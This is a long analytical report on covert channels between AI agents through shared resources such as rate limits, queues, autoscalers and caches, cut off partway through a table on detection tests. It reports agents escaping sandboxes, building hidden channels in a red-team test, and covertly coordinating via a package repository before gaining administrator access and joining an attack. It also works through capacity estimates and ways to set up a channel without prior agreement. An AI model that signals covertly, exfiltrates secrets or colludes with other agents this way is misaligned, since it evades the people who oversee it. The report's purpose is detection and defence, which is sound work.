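In a Yo-Yo attack, an outsider floods a website with requests until its autoscaler adds machines, stops until the autoscaler removes them, and then starts again. The site is slow during each scale-up, and its owner pays for machines that then stand idle. To time the bursts, the outsider, who can't see the owner's records, has to work out when scaling has finished.

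Cohen Gadol (2016), in *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, tested autoscaling on Amazon's EC2 service with a simple web server that used a lot of processor time per request. The server normally handled 10 requests a second on one machine, and each burst added 40. In one configuration, the autoscaler added capacity when processor use stayed above 50% for a minute and removed it when use stayed below 10% for a minute. In another, it could add several machines at once.

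The outsider used probe requests to tell when a scale-up had finished. As long as they took more than 1,000 milliseconds, the site was still waiting for machines. The end of a scale-down was harder to detect, because a nearly idle site responds quickly however many machines it has. The outsider had to send a burst of requests too small to trigger scaling and see whether it slowed the site. If machines disappeared one at a time, the outsider first had to learn how slowly the site responded to such a burst with no extra machines running.

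Cohen Gadol describes the 1,000-millisecond threshold as a rule of thumb and gives no error rate for it, so the channel's capacity can't be calculated from the experiment. The outsider also knew when to expect a change because it had created the bursts itself. B would have to recognize a change caused by A amid other agents' load. But a cooperating A could make its changes large and regular, which a victim has no reason to do.

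Ben David and Bremler-Barr repeated the attack on Google's Kubernetes service. They added 20 times the normal load for ten minutes, paused for twenty minutes, and repeated the cycle. The service grew to 120 pods, and the number of machines rose from 4 to 32. They fixed the timing in advance and followed the scaling with monitoring tools, so the experiment shows how strongly one party's load can affect an autoscaler but doesn't measure how well another party can infer its state from outside.

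### Channels between functions on the same server

On a serverless platform, customers upload small programs called functions, and the provider decides which servers run them and how many instances to start. Two functions on the same physical server share hardware such as the memory bus, which connects the processors to memory. When one function uses the bus heavily, the other can detect the effect.

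Yelam and colleagues tested this on AWS Lambda in 2021. Wilson (2023), in *Covert Cloud Communication with Lambdas*, reproduces their abstract, which reports that a detector based on the memory bus identified functions running on the same server within seconds. For every 1,000 functions deployed, the researchers could establish hundreds of channels, each carrying about 200 bits a second. A single channel at that rate is twice as fast as what the Orange Book called high, and could send one of Gligor's 64-bit keys in about a third of a second. The abstract gives no error rate, so the capacity may be lower.

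Scaling affects where functions run, but it didn't carry these messages. A customer who runs many functions at once is more likely to have two on the same server, or one on the same server as another customer's function. In 2018, *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms* reported that a customer of Microsoft's Azure Functions could arrange to share a virtual machine with another customer.

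Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, looked for scheduling rules that make such sharing more likely. They simulated four schedulers, including one modelled on the reported behaviour of Google Cloud Run. That scheduler starts a function on one server and spreads it to others as the load grows, so a customer can reach more servers by creating more load. The researchers also observed similar behaviour in Azure, where they placed functions from different accounts on the same machine. They did not study how to extract data once functions share a server.

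The second step is harder on a busy cloud. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) point out in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that most earlier demonstrations of leaks through the processor's cache took place on quiet local machines, whereas other customers' activity makes a public cloud very noisy. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, nevertheless demonstrated a leak between customers on Google Cloud Run, through a side channel rather than a covert channel.

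These results matter to an agent platform if A and B can run code in containers on the same server. Slowing the autoscaler wouldn't stop them from using the memory bus, so the operator would have to keep them on separate hardware. Shao and colleagues put the cheapest dedicated server on AWS at $323 a month, which they say is more than ten times the cost of running the same workload on a serverless platform.

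### An estimate from Kubernetes defaults

If B can see the number of pods, A could send it about 11 bits an hour, or 0.003 bits a second, through scaling itself. A sends a 1 by creating enough load to trigger a scale-up and then stopping, and a 0 by doing nothing. The controller takes up to 15 seconds to react and then waits 300 seconds before removing the extra pods, so each one-bit cycle takes about 315 seconds.

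This is about a thirtieth of the lowest rate at which Gligor's guide recommends action. But A could still send one of his 64-bit keys in less than six hours, while the key is still in use.

A can send more by varying the moment of each scale-up. Suppose successive scale-ups must be at least 21 control periods apart (315 seconds), but A can wait 22, 23 or any larger number. If B can tell which control period each one falls in, the counting formula for signals of different lengths gives

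2^(−21c) + 2^(−22c) + 2^(−23c) + … = 1

where c is the capacity in bits per control period. The solution is about 0.156, or 38 bits an hour, more than three times the simple estimate.

A could send even faster than that, because it doesn't have to wait for the pool to shrink before making it grow again. If the pool has room for ten more pods and B can see each one arrive, A could send ten bits in two and a half minutes by either adding a pod or not in each control period. The pool would then take five minutes to shrink before A could start again, which gives about 80 bits an hour. The steps would probably be slower in practice. When the controller calculates whether to scale up further based on processor use, it counts pods that aren't ready yet as using none, so A would need to put more load on the pods that are ready.

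Load from other agents causes errors, and the cool-down prolongs them. A brief burst from a third agent can keep extra pods running for five minutes, long enough to corrupt a whole cycle. If B misreads one cycle in ten, with 0s and 1s equally affected, the simple scheme's capacity drops from 11 bits an hour to about 6.

A also has to add more load to trigger scaling in a larger pool. If four pods are exactly at their target, A has to add more than 10% to their total load, which is less than half of one pod's normal work. With 100 pods, A has to add the work of more than ten, which would cost more and be easier to see in the telemetry.

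The channel is slower if B can detect only the arrival of whole machines. Ben David and Bremler-Barr calculate from their timings that a full cycle takes about 22 minutes, so B would see fewer than three cycles an hour. LangChain's autoscaler waits 30 minutes before scaling down, which allows at most two cycles an hour.

### How scaling weakens other channels

Many contention channels depend on scarce resources, and an autoscaler makes those resources less scarce. In a job queue, for example, A has to fill every worker the platform adds, so each further signal takes more work, and B stops waiting when a new worker has a free slot.

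The Google experiment offers some evidence for this. Ben David and Bremler-Barr scored each attack on an index of extra response time, averaged over the whole attack. Repeated bursts scored 1.66 on a group of virtual machines but 1.15 on Kubernetes, where new pods start within seconds. A constant flood of the same strength scored 0.75 on Kubernetes, because most of the slowdown came at the beginning, before new capacity was ready.

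Autoscaling takes time to add capacity. If A's burst ends before a new pod is ready, B slows down as much as it would in a fixed pool. In Cohen Gadol's model, bursts too short to trigger scaling still cause nearly as much overload as a continuous attack. So autoscaling does little against a queueing channel whose signals last only a few seconds.

Scarcity also returns when the pool reaches its maximum size or the operator's budget runs out. A's extra load then delays B for as long as A keeps it up. Cohen Gadol recommends considering a maximum to limit the bill, but warns that it can bring back the denial of service that scaling was meant to prevent. With a lower maximum, A also needs less load to fill the pool and signal through B's wait.

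Some resources don't grow with the worker pool. Ten more workers don't raise the limit on model requests or let two agents update the same database row at once. They may worsen contention for the model quota, because more agents can send requests at the same time.

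## What tests and incidents with AI agents have shown

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the programs that sent and received the signals. In October 2026, OpenAI published the results of a test in which AI agents did this work. Agents in separate sandboxes passed information to each other through storage load and processor time, but OpenAI had asked them to communicate and gave them a lot of help. Agents have also communicated without being asked, most extensively in an incident in July 2026. They left written messages in a service they all used, so they didn't need to signal through resource contention.

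### OpenAI's containment test

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training escaped its offline environment by exploiting a mistake in the network settings. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to look for other weaknesses in copies of its research systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) gives the teams' goals as reaching the live internet, crossing an internal security boundary, and communicating between isolated sandboxes. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber.

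For the third goal, OpenAI put agents in separate microVMs (small virtual machines) on the same physical computers and asked them to exchange made-up secrets. The agents had no network connection to each other and no shared files they could write to. Four shared resources still let information through:

- the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data
- the load on shared storage
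- processor time in a container that the agents shared
- a cache of TLS certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, in OpenAI's offline copy of the web

Channels that use storage load or processor time are clearly contention channels. Jiang and Wang's disk channel worked through storage load, and processor time is part of the system load on Lampson's list. The processor cache is a borderline case because agents compete for its limited space, but one agent can detect the effect after the other has stopped. The certificate cache is probably closer to a storage channel, because a cached certificate normally remains for a while after the request that added it.

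The hardware routes were covert channels, as this report uses the term, because both agents were cooperating. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), calls them "side-channels".

The test conditions favoured the agents. OpenAI gave them source code for its infrastructure, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. In most of the communication tests, it also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol, meaning a set of rules for sending and reading the signal. Tom's Hardware doesn't say which channels, if any, the agents found without a hint. Before using the processor cache, the agents agreed on a protocol. This met Kemmerer's fourth condition, a way to start the exchange and keep it in order, so the cache test doesn't show whether two agents could communicate without an agreed protocol.

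Researchers had already used a cache channel in 2017 to carry a remote login session between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The October test showed that agents can now build such a channel when asked, including the encoding.

According to Tom's Hardware, most of the channels were slow and hard for models to exploit. The article gives no bit rates or error rates, so "slow" could mean a few bits a minute or hundreds a second. The copied systems may also have been quieter than a busy platform, where other programs' disk activity could disrupt a storage-load channel, as it disrupted Jiang and Wang's.

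Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI responded by disclosing and fixing flaws in several virtual machine programs and adding monitoring checks for models that try to collaborate. The fixes make it harder for an agent to escape its virtual machine, but they wouldn't alone stop two agents from slowing each other down. The new checks address that problem more directly, though how well they work will depend on what activity they cover.

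OpenAI also decided to train its most capable models without internet access. If Agent B in the running example lost its web access in the same way, Agent A could still signal to it, but B would have a harder time getting the message out of the company. However, OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the test agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened network restrictions.

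In November 2026, Niranjan Deshpande and David Africa showed that two models could exchange information because they shared an inference server (a machine that runs models), according to Tom's Hardware's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors*. Deshpande and Africa called the setup "quite contrived", and the models knew the protocol in advance.

### The message board of July 2026

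In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox to isolate it from the others, but all the agents could install software from the same package repository, called Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own systems.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had turned the repository into a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

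The repository served as a storage channel, where one agent left text and others read it later, much as Lampson's program might write to a file that the program's owner can read. No agent had to use up a resource or measure a delay. The permissions for installing packages were enough to leave a message. Wijk and colleagues understood that the repository wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating.

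The agents first noticed one another through a side channel. The repository showed which packages other agents had fetched, so an agent could tell that others were running in parallel before any of them tried to communicate. Then one agent, stuck on a task it considered impossible, posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages between them.

Newly arrived agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This gives some support to Schroeder de Witt's premise that agents may share enough knowledge for a small signal to be useful. But these messages contained words, which are much easier to interpret than a delay.

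Most of the agents that used the board were stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The longer a model could reason, the more likely it was to find the board and take part. An operator looking for unauthorized communication might therefore start with agents that have hard or broken tasks and are allowed to reason for a long time.

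Agents had started leaving such notes earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that needed a missing file on 12 May and left a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful, and says that further training then reinforced it. OpenAI also calls these improvised routes "side channels", but its examples are notes and files left on shared systems, not signals sent by changing the load on a system.

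Collusion.wiki describes a separate case in which agents also communicated through stored text. Its preliminary findings cover about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on public wikis between May and July 2026, mostly to share answers to timed research tasks.

### Contention as an accident

Resource contention occurred around the July incident, but agents did not use it to send messages. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made the repository unavailable. OpenAI's incident responders followed up on an alert the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the repository offline and rebuilt it, which erased an earlier message board. The board that Wijk and colleagues studied appeared on 8 July, after the rebuild.

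OpenAI says that an internal team saw message board activity in late May, before the July outage. On 27 June, responders investigating suspicious network activity traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the repository to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The overload in July drew attention to the service without revealing that agents were communicating, and the leaders who handled the outage still didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

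Some agents also ran into contention. In a message quoted by OpenAI, one complained that others were updating a shared repository so often that they blocked its queue, and that they had ignored requests to pause. Another agent received a 503 error and guessed that too much activity had overloaded the service. Wijk and colleagues list this agent among those that were losing access to systems they had been using, so its guess may well have been wrong. Both agents treated contention as an obstacle rather than a message. A failed request often looks the same whether another agent, an administrator or a fault caused it, which makes it hard for any receiver to interpret.

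### What the tests and incidents leave open

| Case | Had anyone asked the agents to communicate? | What carried the information | Was it contention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, October 2026 | Yes, usually with a channel or protocol supplied | Processor cache, storage load, processor time, certificate cache | Clearly so for storage load and processor time |
| Inference server, November 2026 | Yes, with the protocol supplied | The effect of one model's work on another's computation | Related to it, but the signal wasn't a wait |
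| Package repository, July 2026 | No | Stored text | No |
| Public wikis, May to July 2026 | No | Stored text | No |

The tests show that agents can use a contention channel when someone asks them to and helps them. In the incidents, agents looked for each other unprompted and used shared storage when it was easy to write to. None of this evidence, nor the later inference-server result, shows agents spontaneously signalling through rate limits, job queues or locks.

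The October test is most relevant to platforms where agents can run their own code on the same physical computer. Operators of these platforms should assume that A and B could signal through the machine's load if they had a plan. The test is much weaker evidence about agents that can only call tools and share a model quota, because it used storage and hardware inside one computer, which programs can measure far more precisely than a model can time its own requests.

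Agents might turn to contention once nothing easier is available, but the two kinds of evidence together don't show that they will, because these incidents didn't test it. When OpenAI rebuilt the repository, it removed the shared password from new jobs and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents had found another place in the repository to leave text, so they had no reason to try anything harder.

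Contention would also have been too slow for most of what the agents sent. The first message on the main board was 47 characters long, or 376 bits at eight bits a character. The noisy quota channel described earlier carries about 32 bits an hour, so it would need nearly 12 hours to transmit that message. Compression might reduce that to a few hours, but the agents were also exchanging whole files. A slow channel would be more useful to agents that already had a plan and needed to send only a yes or no.

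The July investigation could also have missed signals sent through contention. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for text associated with the main board. That search wouldn't have found agents that communicated only through delays. The transcripts did include the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators might have seen a plan to signal through load if one of the selected agents had made one. But AI models did most of the reading, and the investigators often found the models' work unreliable.

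## Whether agents could start a channel without agreeing on clocks or a code

Even if Agent A can change what Agent B observes, B won't receive a message unless it knows what to look for. The two agents need compatible assumptions about which resource carries the signal, when a message starts, how long each symbol lasts, and what each symbol means. In OpenAI's October test, people usually supplied a protocol or pointed the agents to the channel. Without such help, A and B would have to arrive at the same convention separately or learn one by trial and error.

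No one appears to have published a test of whether agents could start a contention channel this way. Indirect evidence from coordination games played by language models, information theory, and older work on covert channels suggests that two copies of a model could often make the same choices, and that unknown timing would slow a channel without preventing it. Starting a channel by trial and error looks much harder, because the agents would rarely find out whether a message had arrived.

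### Forty possible conventions

Suppose five shared resources could carry the signal, a symbol could last one, two, five or ten minutes, and heavy use could mean either yes or no. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 possible conventions, not counting the choice of start time. If A and B each pick one uniformly at random, their choices match once in 40 tries on average.

Agents with the same preferences do better. If each independently picks convention i with probability pᵢ, they match with probability

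p₁² + p₂² + … + p₄₀²

If each agent has a 0.5 probability of picking one particular convention, both pick it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. They can also match on one of the other 39, so the overall match rate is at least 25%. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one match is at least 94% with this shared preference, compared with 22% if both agents choose uniformly at random from all 40.

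If B can record the state of all five resources, it can try all 40 conventions on the record afterwards, so it may not have to guess everything in advance. A long message would probably make sense under only one convention, but a single yes or no makes sense under any of them, and reading it with the wrong polarity gives the opposite answer. A and B therefore most need a shared convention for very short messages, which are the ones that concern Schroeder de Witt.

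### Why copies of one model may choose alike

Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, which economists call a focal point. For example, if two people will win a prize only if they both call heads or both call tails, they usually both call heads.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 16 language models on open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When a reward depended on giving the same answer, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. The rate at which two copies agree can't exceed the probability of their most common answer, so that answer must have had an average probability of at least 72%. A probability of 0.5 for one convention is therefore plausible, although choosing a resource to signal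 through is a much less familiar task than naming a city. The researchers also told the models to match, whereas A would first have to think of signalling.

Pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, but the overall pattern was the same. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average. Copies seem to agree mainly because they have similar habits, so hiding from A that B runs on the same model may not help much.

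Some of these habits are simple. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments with people. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, but more reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so this habit could lead two copies to different answers, but it would lead A and B to the same tool on a platform that gives them the same list of tools in the same order.

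Agents can sometimes coordinate without labels or a common list. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who each choose one of ten identical levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one, for an expected score of 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead, both can choose it because it is the odd one out, and they score 0.9 every time, compared with an average of about 0.11 if they choose at random among the other nine. The paper's training method, other-play, finds this solution by pairing an agent with partners that may have relabelled the equivalent options. In ordinary self-play, agents train together and settle on one of the nine better levers, but agents from separate training runs settle on different ones.

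On an agent platform, the equivalent of the odd lever might be the only queue with a single worker. If all five resources look alike, though, removing arbitrary habits doesn't tell the agents which to use. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes this point about symmetric options and proposes giving agents a signal based on shared attention. An outage notice that both A and B can read might have the same effect by drawing their attention to one resource.

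### Why similarity can also leave agents stuck

A channel also needs one agent to send while the other listens. If two copies reason identically, both may send or both may wait.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication, telling each model that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 matched the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 was the worst possible outcome. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 because the copies kept making the same choice. The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. Ballestero and colleagues also rewarded different answers in their own test, and found that copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

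In the running example, A has the contracts and B has web access, so if each knows or guesses the other's role, they can tell which of them should send. This is harder in a pool of identical workers that each hold some confidential data, because several might send at once and garble each other's signals. Sinishaw and colleagues found that coordination was unreliable in groups of four to six agents, and that it got worse when each agent had three possible actions instead of two. But they tested only open-weight models in groups, because hosted models would have cost too much.

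### What a signal means, and whether to send one

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a game that isolates the problem of meaning. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both players gain if the action suits the state. With two states and two signals, there are two perfect conventions, each the reverse of the other. If the sender follows one and the receiver follows the other, the receiver is wrong every time. With four states and four signals, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

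Both agents might read heavy use of a quota as "yes" without arranging it beforehand, because using up a quota takes deliberate effort and leaving it alone doesn't. The models' tendency to agree with each other makes this plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

Lewis's game can also settle into a state where the agents don't communicate. A gains nothing by changing the load if B never watches it, and B gains nothing by watching if A never signals, so neither has a reason to change first. In the basic version of the game, signaling uses no resources, but on a platform each signal would use requests or compute, which could slow down A's own work. A would therefore need some reason to think that B was watching.

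### Finding the start of a message

Lampson's programs used two extra files to stay synchronized. According to Gligor's guide, the sender can instead include synchronization in the data, though this slows the channel somewhat. But in the guide's examples of channels that use processor time, the parties agree beforehand on when to send.

If A and B share a code but not a start time, B can search for the message. *Communication under Strong Asynchronism* (2007) shows that the longest period B can search and still decode reliably grows exponentially with the length of the message, at a rate that depends on how different a signal looks from silence. In the earlier quota example, the gateway refuses B's request 10% of the time when A is idle and 90% when A uses up the quota, so the limit is about e^(1.76N) minutes for a message of N symbols. For ten symbols this is about 80 years, but the theorem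 is exact only for very long messages, so the real limit would be much shorter.

The limit is so generous because a run of refusals rarely happens by chance. If refusals are independent and occur in 10% of minutes, six in a row will happen about once every two years. But on a real platform, another agent's long job could easily cause such a run, so B would see what looks like the start of a message whenever the platform was busy.

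### Losing count of the symbols

A and B may also disagree about how long a symbol lasts. Suppose A changes its load every 60 seconds, but B takes a reading every 66 seconds. In 11 minutes, A sends 11 symbols and B takes 10 readings, so B misses one. If B reads too often, it counts some symbols twice.

A missing symbol does more damage than a wrong one, because B doesn't know where the gap is. If A sends 10110 and B misses the second symbol, B records 1110, with every symbol after the gap one place too early. In the 1960s, Roland Dobrushin studied channels in which each symbol can produce no output, one output or several. According to *On the Capacity of Memoryless Channels with Synchronization Errors* (2011), he proved that these channels still have a Shannon capacity if each symbol is affected independently.

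*Channels with Markov Synchronization Errors* (2024) gives upper limits for a channel that loses symbols at random but never changes them. The table applies these limits to a quota channel that carries one symbol a minute and has no other errors. The middle column uses the standard formula for a channel in which the receiver knows which symbols are missing.

| Symbols lost | Bits an hour if B knows which are missing | Bits an hour if B doesn't know |
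|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 54 | At most 41 |
| 50% | 30 | At most 13 |

These limits apply to independent losses. The paper shows that a channel can carry more information at the same average loss if its losses depend on one another. A steady difference between two clocks is even more predictable, so B could correct for it after noticing the pattern. B can also take several readings per symbol, which makes it easier to see where each symbol ends but uses more requests.

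Wang and Lee (2005), in *Capacity estimation of non-synchronous covert channels*, applied this kind of model to computer security. They criticized previous estimates for assuming that the sender and receiver were already synchronized, or that synchronizing required no overhead. They concluded that reliable communication is possible without any synchronization mechanism, but at a lower rate. Poor timing alone therefore wouldn't prevent A and B from communicating, but the estimates given earlier for A and B are too high if the agents don't know when each symbol begins.

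### What can serve as a clock

To detect a delay, B needs something to compare it with. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, developed a model that writers usually explain with two clocks. A can speed up or slow down one clock, and B uses the other as a reference. Either clock can be any series of events. For example, B might count how many steps of its own work it completes before a queued job finishes.

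An agent platform contains many possible timing references. Tool results often include timestamps, and a quota that resets for everyone at the same moment gives A and B a common starting point. The reset period is also an obvious choice of symbol length, such as one minute for a quota that resets every minute. If each agent has its own accurate clock, they can both start on the hour without needing a common event.

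Agents have more trouble coordinating if their clocks are unreliable and independent. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, examined a defence that gives each processor its own clock with randomly spaced ticks. The receiver gets events only on its own ticks, which the sender can't see, so the sender doesn't know when to start or stop a signal. Gray expected this to slow the channel considerably but could not calculate its capacity.

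The defence weakens if the sender can quickly read data that the receiver writes. The receiver can then report each tick, and the sender can time its signals to match. The rules for multilevel databases described earlier allow information to flow in this direction, and agent platforms often do too. If A normally receives B's web research, B can tell A when it is ready and could suggest a code in a report that looks ordinary. An operator who blocks only messages from A to B may therefore leave the agents an easy way to plan.

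### Learning a code from feedback

Agents that start with different conventions might still learn a shared one. Oded Goldreich, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan developed a general theory of this problem, goal-oriented communication, which treats communication as a means to an end. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) describes an approach in which the parties learn from each other's behaviour without a common language. The central idea is that an agent can try one way of communicating after another, as long as it can sense whether it is making progress towards its goal.

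Suppose A keeps to one of the 40 conventions and B tries a different one in each task. If B always finds out whether it read the message correctly, and a lucky guess is unlikely, it needs 20.5 tasks on average, or most of a day if each task lasts an hour. B can learn faster by recording every resource and testing all 40 conventions on the same record. If A sends a random yes or no each time and B later learns the right answer, each task rules out about half of the remaining wrong conventions. After six tasks, fewer than one of the 39 wrong conventions will remain on average. Noise would make both methods slower.

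*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a pair of frontier agents can improvise a code under favourable conditions. The agents exchanged messages and learned after each round whether they had succeeded, so the study did not test resource-contention channels.

Contention provides much poorer feedback. Sending eight symbols takes eight minutes through a one-minute quota and at least four hours through LangChain's autoscaler. If each symbol has a 10% chance of error, all eight arrive correctly only 43% of the time. B might therefore try the right convention but reject it because the message came through garbled.

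B also has to find out when it has misread the signal. If A's secret is whether the archive contains a merger agreement, B's web research is unlikely to confirm the answer. A can't see what B concluded unless it receives B's output. A joint score would help both agents, as would a task that fails visibly when B misunderstands.

### How likely this is, and what a platform can withhold

Agents are most likely to start a channel if they run on the same model, have different roles and can see the same clock. They may then share a convention from the start and need little feedback. They might also have learned one in training. Hu and colleagues show that agents trained together can develop conventions that outsiders don't share, and Schroeder de Witt argues that an observer generally can't predict such conventions. An operator therefore can't assume that two agents have no shared convention just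 because they run in separate sandboxes.

But in the focal-point experiments, models had a clear instruction to match and usually a question with obvious possible answers. Agent A would have to think of signalling through load, pick a resource that agent B is watching, and keep going without any sign that B has noticed. Both agents would also have to interpret events the same way, even though those events usually have an innocent cause. Two agents on a busy platform with no shared history and no feedback seem much more likely to fail than to succeed. That is less reassuring for a defender with thousands of agents, because even a small chance of success per pair could produce some working channels.

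Operators can make a match less likely by removing what the agents have in common.

| What A and B need | What could supply it | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The same resource | An identical list of tools, or a shared status page | Show each agent only the tools it needs, in a different order |
| A starting point | A common quota reset, or agents launched together | Give agents separate reset times and staggered launches |
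| A symbol length | Precise timestamps, or a published refill period | Round timestamps, or leave them out of what the model sees |
| A meaning | The same model, shared memory, or reports from B to A | Use different models, separate memories and a fixed format for reports |
| Feedback | A joint score, or access to each other's results | Score agents separately and keep results private |

Agents that can run code need stricter control of their clocks, because a program can measure time without a timestamp from the platform. *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (2010) proposed that a cloud provider make programs run deterministically, so that their results can't depend on how long anything took inside the cloud. Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, built a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) that does this for ordinary operating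 systems such as Linux, but it reduces performance by an amount that depends on the workload. This protects against internal timing channels, but if the gateway notifies B that the quota has run out, B can read the signal without a clock.

Most of the changes in the table have drawbacks too. Agents use timestamps to meet deadlines and understand logs, and a team that can't share memory or results may do worse work. The operator can keep precise times in the telemetry while hiding them from the agents. None of these changes will stop two agents that already have a code and can do without the missing references. In the 40-convention example, removing the shared preference cuts the chance of a match from at least one in four to one in 40, but it doesn't reduce what A can send once they match.

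## How well channel use can be detected from resource telemetry

Two agents that already share a code may leave signs of using it in the resource telemetry. Agent A might make bursts of requests that its task doesn't explain, or Agent B might check its quota at suspicious times. Researchers have built detectors that catch known timing channels in networks and processors almost every time, but most need a long record of the channel in use. An operator with 1,000 agents would also have to compare so many pairs that most alarms would be false, even with a very accurate test.

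### What a platform has to record

To look for a channel, the operator needs a record of each event, not just totals. For example, LangChain's control plane logs the number of pending runs, which shows that a queue was long but not whose runs made it long.

| Resource | What to record | What it helps the operator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Each agent's request times, tokens used, refusals and retries, and the allowance left | Did A use the quota in bursts just before B checked it? |
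| Job queue | Who submitted each run, when it entered the queue, started and ended, and which runs held the slots meanwhile | Whose runs made B wait? |
| File or row lock | The holder, the waiter, and the times of each request, grant, release and error | Did A hold locks for longer than its work needed? |
| Autoscaler | The metric that triggered each change, and each agent's share of the load | Whose load started the scale-up? |
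| Counters and status pages | Which agent read which value, and when | Could B have seen the change without waiting? |

The records need a common clock, and they need a separate identity for each agent because several agents may share one key or database account. The operator should also log what reached each model. If the gateway removed the quota headers and B couldn't run code, B can't have read the counter in them.

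### Why averages hide a signal

Suppose A makes 30 requests every minute under the 60-token bucket limit described earlier. To send a 1, A makes them all just before B reads the remaining allowance, so B sees about 30 tokens. To send a 0, A spaces them evenly, and B sees nearly 60. A log of requests per minute shows 30 in both cases, but a log of individual requests shows the difference in timing.

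JitterBug, a keyboard device that leaks typed text by slightly delaying keystrokes, has a similarly small effect on averages. In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) ran a software version of it on recorded network traffic, and the average gap between packets rose by less than 1%, from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds.

A channel can go undetected even with a full list of gap lengths if the list leaves out their order. Another channel in the same study copies its gaps from legitimate traffic, using long ones for 1s and short ones for 0s, so only their sequence looks abnormal.

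The operator usually does not know how long each symbol lasts. *The role of hierarchical entropy analysis in the detection and time-scale determination* describes a method for finding the time scale at which a channel is easiest to detect, and tests it on simulated traffic. Trying many scales requires the original events, and each extra scale adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Regularity and entropy

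Cabuk, Brodley and Shields built a simple network channel and two tests to detect it in *IP Covert Timing Channels* (2004). In each fixed interval, the sender transmits a packet to signal a 1 or stays silent to signal a 0.

The first test measures regularity by splitting 2,000 packets into windows and comparing how much the gaps between packets vary within each window. Legitimate traffic has busy and quiet spells, so this variation changes over time, but in the simple channel it stays nearly constant. The test identified the simple channel with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. It failed when the sender switched between three interval lengths or mixed in legitimate traffic.

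The second test sorts the gaps by length and counts how many are almost the same length as the next. In the simple channel, 40% of neighbouring gaps differed by less than 0.5%, compared with 8% to 11% in recorded web, Telnet and file-transfer traffic. The test usually worked even when the interval changed. But when legitimate traffic replaced half of the channel's packets, it missed at least 87% of the channels. In most settings it also flagged one of the ten legitimate samples, but ten samples are too few to give more than a very rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

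Gianvecchio and Wang used entropy instead. Their first test sorts the gaps between packets into 65,536 bins, with boundaries chosen so that legitimate traffic fills the bins equally. A sample that fills them unevenly gets a low entropy score.

Their second test uses only five bins and measures how uncertain the next gap is, given the gaps before it. In a short sample, most long patterns occur only once, which makes the next gap seem perfectly predictable. To correct for this, the test computes

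corrected entropy = conditional entropy + (share of patterns that occur once × entropy of single gaps)

for patterns of different lengths, and takes the lowest result. The maximum for five bins is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Honest web traffic averaged 1.96, because one gap partly predicts the next. The channel with copied gaps averaged 2.22, because the message bits determined the order and destroyed most of this pattern.

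The table shows how many of 100 samples, each of 2,000 packets, the tests detected.

| Channel | Regularity test | First entropy test | Second entropy test |
|---|---|---|---|
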